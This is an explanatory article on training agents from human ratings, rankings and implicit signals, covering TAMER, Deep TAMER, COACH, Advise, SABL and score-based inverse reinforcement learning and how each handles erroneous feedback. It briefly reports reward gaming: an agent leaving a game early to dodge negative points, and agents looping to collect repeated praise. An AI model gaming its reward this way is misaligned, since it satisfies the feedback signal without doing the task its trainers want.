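# Training agents on human ratings and rankings, and whether the methods assume error-free feedback

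## What does it mean to train an agent on human evaluations?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, its situation changes and it receives a number that measures how well that step went. Over many attempts, it shifts toward behaviour that earns higher numbers. An engineer usually writes the rule for calculating these numbers in advance. This is easy for a video game that already keeps score, but very hard for a household robot, because nobody has a formula for how well a kitchen is kept. Even a formula that is nearly right can lead to unintended behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that left a game early to avoid negative points.

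Training on human evaluations replaces the reward formula with a person, who watches the agent and judges its behaviour. An algorithm then converts the judgements into something the agent can maximise. In some systems the person is the only source of the goal, which is what Kaufmann and colleagues mean by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method best known from training chatbots. In other systems the judgements only speed up learning for an agent that already has its own reward, usually one that arrives too rarely to teach it much.

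### A maze and its vocabulary

In a simple example, an agent moves through a ten-by-ten grid with walls and a target in one fixed cell while a person watches. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) built a maze like this for their experiments in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*. The example is small enough to use for defining all the terms.

The *state* is the cell the agent stands in. An *action* is one of four moves: up, down, left or right. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* is the number the agent receives for a single step, here 1 for the step that reaches the target and 0 for every other step. A *trajectory* is the record of states and actions over a whole attempt, and a *segment* is a short stretch of it.

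Agents maximise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards counting for less:

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

τ stands for the trajectory, and γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, an agent that reaches the target on its third move earns a return of 0.9², or 0.81, while one that takes five moves earns about 0.66. The discount makes the shorter route worth more, even without an instruction to hurry.

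Two further quantities describe single moves. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The average of Q over the actions the policy would choose is the value of the state, V(s). The *advantage* is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It measures how much better a move is than what the agent would typically have done there.

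Suppose the agent stands three moves from the target. In this cell, it steps toward the target half the time and bumps into a wall the other half. Everywhere else it moves correctly. The good step has a Q of 0.81. The bump wastes a turn, so its Q is 0.9 times V, the value of the cell. Solving for V gives about 0.74, which makes the Q of the bump about 0.66. The good step therefore has an advantage of roughly +0.07 and the bump one of −0.07. Once the agent has practised until it always takes the good step, the Q of that step is still 0.81, but V has also risen to 0.81. The advantage is now zero because the step is no better than what the agent usually does in that cell.

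The distinction matters when a person presses a button marked "good", because the algorithm's designer has to decide whether the press stands for a reward, an action value or an advantage. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes algorithms that use each interpretation. TAMER, an early button-press method, treats the press as an action value.

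### Where a person's judgement comes in

The person watching the agent in the maze can evaluate it in three ways. She can rate a single action, such as by pressing "bad" when the agent turns into a dead end. She can score a whole attempt after it ends, say four out of ten. Or she can watch two or more attempts and compare them. With two, she chooses the better one, and with three or more, she puts them in order, which is called a ranking.

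Ratings of single actions are the easiest to learn from because each judgement applies to a specific move, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that giving them is tedious and often impractical. Scoring a whole attempt lets the person see where the agent was heading. However, it creates a problem known as credit assignment, because a score of four out of ten for a forty-move attempt does not show which moves lost the six points.

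Ratings and scores are also difficult to give because the person has to keep a steady scale in her head, so that a four today means the same as a four yesterday. Choosing between two attempts removes most of that burden, because she can judge each attempt against the other. However, a choice carries little information. Algorithms usually infer a reward from choices using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula in which the better option is more likely to be chosen.

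All of these are *evaluative feedback*, which indicates how good some behaviour was but not what to do instead. If the person presses "bad" after the agent turns right, that rules out one move and leaves three. Evaluation differs from *demonstration*, in which the person walks the maze herself and produces a list of states, each paired with the action she took. It also differs from *advice*, such as "go left here".

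Evaluations give an agent less information than demonstrations, but people can often judge a task they cannot perform. Zhang and colleagues compare the trainer to a sports coach, who cannot perform at the athlete's level but whose comments still help. They also cite Warnell and colleagues (2018), whose agents, trained on human feedback, became better at the task than their trainers. Some feedback is both an evaluation and a demonstration. Someone who grabs a robot's moving arm and pushes it onto a different path shows that the first path was bad and demonstrates a better one.

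### Explicit and implicit feedback

A person who presses "bad" gives explicit feedback, acting deliberately and knowing what the button is for. She may also wince, which is implicit feedback. These terms come from information retrieval, the study of search systems, as Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton explain in *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018). Designers of such systems had long asked users to mark which documents were relevant so that the next search could do better, but users were reluctant. Kelly and Teevan's 2003 bibliography, *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference*, attributed this to the effort required and a benefit that was not always apparent. Designers could instead observe what people did anyway, such as how long they read a page and whether they selected, saved or printed it. Researchers generally thought this evidence less accurate than a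 direct answer, but it took no extra effort from users and came in large quantities.

Boukhelifa and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit feedback by the person's purpose and awareness. A person giving explicit feedback knows that the system will treat it as a judgement. A person giving implicit feedback is pursuing their own task and may not know that anyone is drawing conclusions from it. By the same distinction, *explicit feedback* to an agent is evaluation that a person gives deliberately, knowing it is meant for the learner. *Implicit feedback* is evaluation inferred from reactions or actions that the person did not make in order to evaluate.

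A frown can be explicit or implicit feedback, depending on whether the person means it to teach the agent. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, collected implicit feedback by filming people's faces while they watched an agent drive a simulated taxi. They told the participants only that their reactions were "being recorded for research purposes". In several earlier studies of facial expressions, the experimenters had asked participants to teach with their faces, so by the definition above those participants were giving explicit feedback.

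Authors have used "implicit" for at least three different things, which makes the literature confusing to read side by side.

Cui and colleagues prefer to use the term for unintended reactions, meaning facial expressions, gestures and tone of voice that a person does not direct at the agent.

Xu and colleagues use brain signals as implicit feedback. When a person notices an error, the electrical activity of her brain shows a characteristic dip, the *error-related potential* (ErrP), which electrodes on the scalp can detect. Volunteers watched the agent in silence, and a decoding program worked out which moves had provoked the dip. This fits the definition of implicit feedback a little awkwardly, since a volunteer who sits in an electrode cap assessing an agent's moves knows that her judgement is of interest. The signal is still implicit because she does nothing to send it.

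The third sense is what a trainer's silence implies. If the agent turns left and the trainer presses no button, the trainer may approve, disapprove or be distracted. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, Pilarski and colleagues (2011) counted silence as a reward of zero. But some trainers mostly praise right moves and ignore wrong ones, so their silence suggests disapproval, while others mostly punish wrong moves, so their silence suggests approval. Cederborg and colleagues (2015) found that they could change what silence meant by changing the instructions to the trainers.

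*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the idea to the choice of which kind of feedback to give. Someone who switches a robot off has also chosen not to correct it or speak to it, and that choice gives information about how bad the situation looked.

With language models, the term "implicit feedback" has moved back toward its origins in search. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) uses it for what people do with a chatbot's answer, such as copying, liking or sharing it. Silence is still ambiguous, because in the paper's model a user copies an answer only if they like it and bother to act. An answer that nobody copied may therefore have pleased everyone who read it. Counting likes as implicit feedback is debatable, since pressing a "like" button is a deliberate evaluation, even if the person isn't thinking about training a model.

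### How feedback can be wrong

Feedback can be called wrong only by comparison with some standard. In the maze this is simple, because the shortest route to the target is a fact. It helps to distinguish four kinds of problems.

*Random error* consists of mistakes that do not depend on what the person is judging. For example, a trainer might press the wrong button one time in five, whatever the agent has just done. Repeating the judgement makes such mistakes matter less. If she judges the same move three times, the majority of her presses is right about 90 per cent of the time, and with eleven presses this rises to nearly 99 per cent.

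*Systematic error* biases feedback in the same direction each time the same kind of behaviour occurs. For example, the trainer dislikes any step away from the target, so she marks down every step of a detour, even though the walls make it necessary. More of her feedback only strengthens the agent's estimate that the detour is bad.

*Delay* attaches a correct judgement to the wrong action. For example, if an agent turns into a dead end and then backs out, a late "bad" can punish the backing out. In one test by Xu and colleagues, people labelled a maze agent's moves with key presses. With a move every 1.5 seconds, participants who labelled at least half the moves took an average of 364 milliseconds to mark a correct move and 539 to mark a wrong one. At two moves a second, a press that took 539 milliseconds would land on the next move. Facial reactions are even harder to match to the right event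 because, as Cui and colleagues note, the lag varies and people sometimes react in anticipation.

*Drift* is a change over time in the standard a trainer uses to judge the agent. For example, a trainer might praise the agent's first correct turns at a junction, then come to expect them and stop giving feedback on them.

Whether fading praise is a mistake depends on how the algorithm interprets it. If a button press stands for an action value, less praise implies that the action has become worse, and the agent may unlearn it. If a press stands for an advantage, fading praise is accurate. In the maze, the advantage of the good step fell from +0.07 to zero as the agent mastered it, and the trainer's praise fell too. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) counts fading praise among the desirable training strategies, partly because it spares the trainer from giving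 feedback indefinitely.

Feedback that must be decoded from a person's brain activity or facial expressions can go wrong in a second way. The person may notice the agent's mistake, but the decoding program may miss her reaction. The agent then receives a wrong label, just as it would if she had pressed the wrong button.

### What Xu and colleagues claimed

That second point of failure was a practical worry for Xu and colleagues, a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Their ErrP labels were often wrong, so they designed a learning method to tolerate wrong labels and presented this tolerance as one of the new things about their work. To show that it was new they had to say what others had done. Of "a long line of papers" on reinforcement learning from human feedback they cited five:

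- Daniel and colleagues (2015), *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*
- El Asri and colleagues (2016), *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*
- Wang, Liang and Manning (2016), *Learning Language Games through Interaction*
- Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), *Model-free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*
- Christiano and colleagues (2017), *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*

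These works, they wrote, deal only with feedback or labels that people give explicitly, and "they all assume human feedback is noiseless".

The sentence makes two independent claims, one about the kind of feedback and one about errors. The claim about errors is stronger than the same paragraph's description of another group of papers, including TAMER, in which mistakes in human feedback "are not specifically tackled". A method that allows for mistakes in its model of the person but does nothing more about them would fit the milder description and contradict the stronger one. Taken literally, "noiseless" rules out errors of any kind, so even a model that expected slips of the finger but had no defence against a trainer who hates detours would contradict it.

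## How does an agent learn from ratings given while it acts?

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presented TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") as a way for people who cannot program to train an agent with two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. The trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses a key whenever she has an opinion about what it just did. The agent learns from each press immediately, so she can see the effect of her feedback while she is still training it. According to Xu and colleagues, TAMER is one of the methods that did not specifically address mistakes in human feedback.

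### TAMER's learning loop

Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer removes most of the credit-assignment problem for the agent. In the maze, she can see the walls and the target, so when she approves a move she has already considered its later consequences. Her rating labels that move, and the agent only has to learn to predict her ratings. This is supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with answers.

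A TAMER agent keeps a model, written Ĥ(s, a), of the number the trainer would give for action a in state s. It repeats the same loop at every time step:

1. It reads h, the total of the trainer's presses since the last step. Three quick approvals make 3.
2. If h is not zero, it subtracts the model's prediction from h and moves the model slightly in the direction of the difference.
3. If h is zero, it leaves the model alone.
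4. It looks at the new state and takes the action with the highest predicted number.

Suppose the model predicts 0.3 for a right turn and the trainer presses "good" once, so the error is 0.7. With a step size of 0.01 and a separate stored number for each move, the prediction rises to 0.307. Knox and Stone's agents used a linear model, which adds up weighted features of the state and action, so one press also changed the predictions for similar moves. With steps this small, the predictions may never reach the numbers the trainer would give. This does no harm as long as they rank the moves correctly, because the agent uses them only to pick the move with the highest prediction.

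In the third step of the loop, the agent doesn't update if the trainer presses nothing, so after she leaves, it keeps what it has learned.

Most learning agents occasionally try a random action in case it turns out better than the one they prefer. TAMER agents usually don't need to, because each "bad" lowers the predicted rating of an unwanted move, and the agent switches once another move has a higher prediction. Knox and Stone noted that this fails if the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

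In a supplement to the paper, Knox and Stone explain how to turn Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, into TAMER. The changes include replacing the reward with the trainer's rating and setting the discount factor γ to 0. The return R(τ) then reduces to its first term, so the agent learns to maximize only the next rating. This also makes an action's reward and its value the same quantity, which is why some authors describe TAMER as learning a reward function and others describe it as learning action values.

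Ignoring later praise also keeps the agent from looping forever to collect more of it. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for every step toward the target and nothing for steps away from it, and each later step's praise is discounted by a further factor of 0.9. An agent three steps from the target collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 by walking straight there, which ends the attempt. If it steps forward and back forever, it collects 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.3, so an agent that maximised the sum would never arrive. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* lists such "positive reward cycles" as a common result of treating human feedback as reward, and people's tendency to praise more than they punish makes them more likely.

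### Which action was the press about?

In Knox and Stone's version of Tetris, each action was the final placement of a falling piece. The agent acted less than once a second, so a trainer could judge each placement before the next. In their other task, Mountain Car, a simulated car in a valley had to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. It chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, so it had acted several more times by the time a trainer pressed a key.

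Knox and Stone dealt with this by dividing each press among the recent steps. They treated the trainer's delay as a random quantity with a known distribution, and gave each step a credit equal to the probability that the press was about that step. For Mountain Car they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. The window is 0.4 seconds long, so a step's credit is the part of it that falls inside the window, divided by 0.4. If the press arrives just as a step ends, the credits are:

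| Step | Time before the press | Part inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 s | none | 0 |
| One earlier | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Two earlier | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The latest step gets no credit because nobody reacts that quickly. The agent then compares the rating with an average of the model's predictions, weighted by each step's credit. If the model predicts 0.4, 0 and 0.8 for the three steps that share the credit, the weighted average is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.4. A single "good" counts as 1, so the error is 0.6, and each step contributes to the model's update in proportion to its credit.

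Some of the praise inevitably goes to the wrong action. Knox and Stone expected this to do little damage because the credit stays among events close together in time. Also, if the neighbouring actions vary from one occasion to the next, the action the trainer likes will collect more credit than the others over many presses. The method depends on a sensible time window, and both average delays that Xu and colleagues measured in their maze would fall inside the one it uses.

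### How well TAMER worked

Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program, and nobody told the trainers how the agent learned. But Knox and Stone advised the Tetris trainers to punish anything related to a bad habit and to reward a long-awaited move heavily, and they offered Russian vodka or a good dinner to the best player. The trainers also practised before the run that counted, so the results come from prepared and fairly motivated people.

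TAMER's Tetris agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by their third game. Of the earlier algorithms that Knox and Stone compared, the best at that stage cleared 5 and needed about 120 games to reach 50. Policy search methods, which try out whole policies over many games and keep the ones that score well, learned nothing for at least the first hundred games but later far outperformed every human-trained agent. One cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of TAMER's trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent any better.

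In Mountain Car, TAMER agents were compared with two versions of Sarsa, one tuned to do well over three attempts and the other over twenty. The TAMER agents beat the first version throughout and the second for about five attempts, after which they and the second version performed similarly. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both versions, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for twenty attempts. A computer science background did not help, although only four trainers lacked one.

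Human ratings therefore greatly reduced the practice needed but did not produce the best final player. In Tetris, the agent could improve only as far as the trainers could see what was wrong and the linear model could represent it.

### Deep TAMER

A linear model needs someone to choose useful features, such as the height of the Tetris stack. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network that takes the screen image as input, in a method called *Deep TAMER*. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a character, releases the ball and can curve it once.

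A trainer gives only about a thousand ratings in a quarter of an hour, which is little data for learning from two screen images that contain 51,200 numbers. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained most of the network beforehand, without a human. They had an agent play at random and trained an autoencoder to summarise the screen in 100 numbers. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The trainer's ratings then only had to teach a small network that took this summary as input.

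They also changed the way in which a rating affects the model. For each recent step, the agent minimises

w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where w is the probability that the rating was about that step. TAMER compares the rating with one blended prediction, so in the Mountain Car example it corrects all three steps using the same error of 0.6. Deep TAMER compares the rating with each prediction separately. The errors would be 0.6, 1 and 0.2, and the step with the lowest prediction would have the furthest to move.

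Warnell and colleagues assumed that a rating arrives 0.2 to 4 seconds after the behavior it refers to. At 20 steps a second, each rating is divided among about 76 steps, so it is only vague evidence about any one of them. To learn more from each rating, the agent stores it with the steps it might refer to, and keeps training on random samples of the stored ratings between new ones.

After ten minutes of practice, nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester by the end. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. Five other people used the original TAMER on the same images and made no progress. Two leading deep reinforcement learning methods also failed to learn anything useful in 15 minutes. Such methods had previously scored only 35 to 70 points out of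 270 after days of training.

Bowling suited the method because its score arrives rarely and a person can easily see whether a throw is going well. The human baseline was also weak, since each trainer played only two games. Even so, the result is good evidence that people can train an agent to do a task better than they can.

A drawback of storing old ratings is that a rating from the second minute still counts in the fourteenth. This makes sense only if the trainer would give the same rating again.

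### Ratings change as the agent improves

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers would raise their standards as the agent improved, and chose learning algorithms that could adapt as the ratings changed, but they had not tested the idea. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as quickly as possible without walking on green ones. After every step, they rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels for treats and praise on one side and for scolding and a mild electric shock on the other. The ratings had no effect, because the experimenters had fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. On the first two walks, some participants saw their dog walk straight through the green cells, some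 saw it take a detour that avoided them but was longer than necessary, and some saw it take the shortest correct route. On the third and last walk, every dog took the same detour.

Everyone saw the same first step in the last walk, but its average rating was +9.8 from people whose dog had improved, −18.3 from those whose dog had behaved as before, and −10.8 from those whose dog had got worse. The first group's ratings differed significantly from the other two. A method that assumes a fixed rating for each move would have to treat this step as both good and bad.

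MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a rating is best understood as an advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Their experiment supports this only in part. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, but participants rated it well below zero. If ratings were advantages, the dog that got worse should also have had the lowest ratings, and it didn't. The experimenters had told participants beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", which may have influenced their expectations. Ratings clearly depended on the dog's history, but they also seem to have depended on how far it was from doing the job properly.

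The algorithm built on this idea is COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an actor-critic method, one part of the program, the actor, chooses actions. Another part, the critic, estimates whether each step went better or worse than expected. COACH puts the human trainer in the critic's place. After each rating f, it changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

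Here π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest, and α is the step size. A positive rating makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The division corrects for the agent taking some actions more often than others and so getting more ratings for them.

If f equals the action value, this rule moves the policy toward higher returns until no small change would improve it. The same holds if we subtract any amount that does not depend on the action, such as V(s), so the advantage works too. The "convergent" in the name refers to this guarantee. It applies when a trainer's ratings match the advantage on average, but the advantage depends on the agent's policy, which a real trainer can only guess at by watching the agent.

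MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The program assigned each press by the trainer to the action six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds before. It also used an *eligibility trace*, a record of past actions that fades with time, to apply the press to earlier actions. For ordinary presses of +1 and −1, the trace faded by half in about 0.45 seconds. For a +4 press, it took almost four minutes to fade by half, so the trainer could use that press to reward everything the robot had done in a session.

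*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that the rule still converges with a long trace if the ratings are exact advantages. A long trace also credits an action with praise for whatever came after it, but this extra credit cancels out on average because advantages average to zero over the actions a policy would choose.

The delay has to be set for each task and trainer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which combined COACH with a neural network, used a delay of one step, a little over a second. It also limited ratings to −1, 0 and 1, so each rating gives the direction of the change but not the size of the advantage.

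The TurtleBot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER it learned only the three simpler ones, such as following a ball, and tended to lose old behaviours as it learned new ones. MacGlashan and colleagues showed why by training the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid presses that added up to a large reward, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both were in view, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it with a single press, it drove off. Suppose TAMER's model predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for driving. A press worth only 1 lowers the estimate for staying, and once that estimate falls below 3, the robot drives. In COACH, any positive reward makes the action more likely, so a small one can't have this effect.

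One of the paper's authors trained the robot in these trials and deliberately used strategies that suit COACH, such as giving less praise for behaviour the robot had already learned. The comparison shows a real weakness in TAMER, but not how often an ordinary trainer would run into it.

### Approval as evidence that an action is right

MacGlashan and colleagues still took the size of a rating seriously. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, had used only its sign. In their algorithm, Advise, the trainer labels an action "right" or "wrong", and each label is correct with probability C. The agent counts the labels for an action and takes the difference, Δ, between the number of "rights" and "wrongs". The probability that the action is the best one, or one of several equally good ones, is then

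C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8 and two more approvals than disapprovals, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. At the same C, one net approval gives 0.8 and three give 0.985. If C is 0.55, two net approvals give 0.60. If C is 0.5, the result is always 0.5 because the labels carry no information.

Approvals and disapprovals have the same chance of being wrong, so each disapproval cancels one approval. Twelve approvals and ten disapprovals therefore count the same as two approvals and no disapprovals.

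The formula is applied to each action separately and starts from even odds. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that each state has exactly one best action, so the probability that an action is best also depends on the alternatives. If an agent in the maze has two net approvals for moving right and no labels for its other three moves, the scores are 0.64 for right and 0.04 for each of the others. The probability that right is best is then 0.64 / (0.64 + 3 × 0.04), or 0.84.

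Advise combines the labels with what the agent learns from an ordinary reward. For each action, the agent multiplies the probability based on the labels by the probability based on its own experience, then rescales the products so they sum to 1. Suppose there are two actions, and two labels give the first a probability of 0.94, while the agent's experience gives it 0.3. The products are 0.94 × 0.3 for the first action and 0.06 × 0.7 for the second, so the first ends up with a probability of 0.87. The labels outweigh the agent's experience here, but they wouldn't if that experience favored the second action strongly enough.

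Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. The teacher was a program with access to the best action in each state, and it gave wrong labels at a chosen rate. With a perfect teacher, Advise beat three other ways of using the feedback in both games. When the teacher labelled half the actions and was right 80 per cent of the time, Advise came first in Frogger, but a method that adds a bonus to approved actions did better in Pac-Man.

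The agent has to be given a value for C, but in practice nobody knows the true value. When the teacher was right 80 per cent of the time, an agent that assumed 55 per cent learned hardly faster than one with no teacher. An agent that assumed 100 per cent learned faster in these games, though Griffith and colleagues warned that overconfidence can make an agent settle on the wrong behaviour when labels are rare.

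The model also assumes that the trainer knows the right answer and that random errors occur only in conveying it to the agent. If a trainer instead marks a necessary detour as wrong five times because she dislikes detours, an agent with C at 0.8 puts the chance that the detour is right at about one in a thousand.

### Learning from silence

Advise ignores actions that the trainer doesn't label. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) tried to learn from those too in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*. Their model uses three probabilities to describe the trainer. She misjudges an action with probability ε. If she thinks the action was right, she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it.

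The probability of silence is (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a right action and εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after a wrong one. Suppose a trainer stays silent after 10 per cent of the actions she judges right (μ⁺ = 0.1) and 90 per cent of those she judges wrong (μ⁻ = 0.9), and misjudges 10 per cent of actions (ε = 0.1). She is then silent after 18 per cent of right actions and 82 per cent of wrong ones. If the agent starts with a 50 per cent estimate that an action is right, one silence lowers the estimate to 18 per cent and a second lowers it to under 5 per cent. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions, so the agent learns nothing from it, and the model treats labels exactly as Advise does with C = 1 − ε.

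An agent using Loftin and colleagues' basic algorithm, SABL, must know the trainer's habits in advance. A second version, I-SABL, estimates them during training. Once the agent has learned the right action in some situations from explicit praise and punishment, it can see how often the trainer stayed silent there after right and wrong actions. It uses that pattern to interpret the trainer's silence in other situations.

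Loftin and colleagues tested the algorithms with people who trained a cartoon dog to chase away rats. Every two seconds a rat appeared from one of twelve points around the screen, and the dog had to run to the correct edge. In 227 sessions with volunteers, trainers mainly rewarded in 125, gave both rewards and punishments in 93, mainly punished in 6 and rarely responded in 3. Some recruits came from dog-training groups, where rewarding without punishing is common. Among paid workers on Mechanical Turk, most sessions contained both rewards and punishments. An agent therefore can't safely assume that a lack of feedback means the same thing from every trainer.

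People also pressed the wrong button. Among actions that received explicit feedback, the estimated error rate was 8.5 per cent for the volunteers and 3.4 per cent in the only Mechanical Turk experiment with a reported figure. One volunteer admitted to "hitting the wrong buttons" at first.

In the first volunteer study, the dog learned the correct response to all twelve positions in 53 per cent of sessions with SABL, compared with 17 and 19 per cent with two simpler algorithms that averaged the feedback as if it were a numerical reward. SABL was set to ignore silence, so its treatment of silence does not explain the difference. One likely reason is that SABL counted only the last press for each action, so a trainer could correct a slip, while the other algorithms added all the presses together.

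The second study compared SABL with I-SABL, and the only relevant difference between them was the use of silence. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in significantly fewer steps. However, only 26 people completed a training session, and in 62 of the 83 sessions they began by mainly rewarding, which is when silence is most informative. The task was also easy in that the dog's choice did not affect where the next rat appeared, so the trainer never had to judge an action by its long-term consequences.

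### What each method takes the trainer's number to mean

Ten approvals in Advise make the agent more certain that an action is right, while ten quick presses in TAMER make the agent rate the action higher than one that earned a single press. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the Advise paper, objected that counting "right" and "wrong" labels in effect turns them into values, but the count measures how certain the agent should be that an action is right, not how good the action is.

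| Method | Meaning of the trainer's number | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on human feedback | A reward to add up over time | Usually counts as a reward of zero |
| TAMER and Deep TAMER | The worth of an action, with its later consequences already included | No new evidence |
| COACH | How much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour | No change to the policy |
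| Advise | A vote on whether the action is right, correct with probability C | No new evidence |
| SABL | A vote on whether the action is right, correct with probability 1 − ε | Evidence for or against the action, depending on the trainer's assumed habits |
| I-SABL | The same as in SABL | The same as in SABL, with habits that the agent estimates during training |

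## How does an agent learn from scores given to whole attempts?

Some behaviour is hard to rate one step at a time. A person who books an appointment through an automated phone line can give the whole call a six, but probably can't score the machine's fourth reply. This is the credit-assignment problem again. People also can't score every attempt, because the agent may practise thousands of times. The usual solution to both problems is to fit a reward function to the scored attempts and use it to train the agent.

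### Spreading a score over the steps

Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot scores each run out of ten. She cares about how many patches of dirt the robot removes and how often it hits the furniture.

| Run | Patches cleaned | Collisions | Her score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 8 |

Suppose each patch changes her score by one fixed amount and each collision by another. No two amounts fit all three runs, because run 3 has exactly the patches and collisions of runs 1 and 2 combined, so it should have scored 10, but she gave it 7. Linear regression finds the amounts that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between her scores and the fitted scores. In this example, the amounts are +2 for a patch and −1 for a collision, and each fitted score differs from hers by one point.

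The robot now has a reward for each step: 2 when it cleans a patch, −1 when it hits something and 0 otherwise. It can use this reward to practise in rooms where the owner has never watched it clean.

El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form. Each state s has a list of d features, φ(s), and its reward is the weighted sum θ·φ(s). The features of a trajectory h add up, with the usual discount, to

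μ(h) = φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

and the weights θ are those that minimise the average of (v − θ·μ(h))² over the scored trajectories, where v is the score. (The cleaning example leaves out the discount.) The regression can separate two features only if they vary separately. If every run had as many collisions as patches, the scores would reveal only the sum of the two weights.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* normally means inferring a reward from an expert's demonstrations. In this version, the attempts can come from any source, including a robot moving at random, and the expert only has to judge them. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr studied the same regression in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (2016), using an older name from a 2013 paper by El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin.

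### Corrupted scores

El Asri and colleagues assumed that a score equals the true return plus an error that averages to zero. The squared error of the learned reward is then roughly proportional to σ²d/n, where σ measures the size of the scoring errors and n is the number of scored attempts. A rater whose errors are twice as large therefore has to score four times as many attempts for the same accuracy. The bound on how much worse the resulting policy can be has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9. The bound also grows if the scored attempts rarely visit the states that matter to a good policy.

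Burchfiel and colleagues assumed nothing about the errors except that none exceeds some size δ. If the fitted scores differ from the given scores by at most ε, the learned policy is worse than the best one by at most 2(δ + ε). The bound has a factor of 2 because the learned reward can overrate the chosen policy by δ + ε and underrate the best one by the same amount. In the cleaning example, ε is 1, so if the owner's scores are never more than a point from her true opinion, the loss is at most 4 points.

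This bound covers errors that are all in the same direction, but collecting more scores doesn't reduce it below 2δ. It also requires the feature totals of both policies to be weighted averages of totals from scored attempts. An average of runs can't be better than the best run in it, so the guarantee applies only if the best possible policy is no better than some attempt the rater has already scored. For policies outside that range, the possible error grows. A run with eight patches and no collisions has 2⅔ times the feature totals of run 1, so its predicted value could be off by 2⅔ × 2, or about 5.3 points.

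Both groups tested the method with programs in place of human raters. El Asri and colleagues generated 50 random problems with 100 states each, added random errors to scores between 0 and 10, and rounded the results to whole numbers. The learned policy came closer to the best one as the number of scored attempts increased. They then kept the number of attempts at 500 and raised the standard deviation of the errors from 0 to 5, half the length of the scale. The policies were good when the errors were small, but became worse and more variable as the errors grew.

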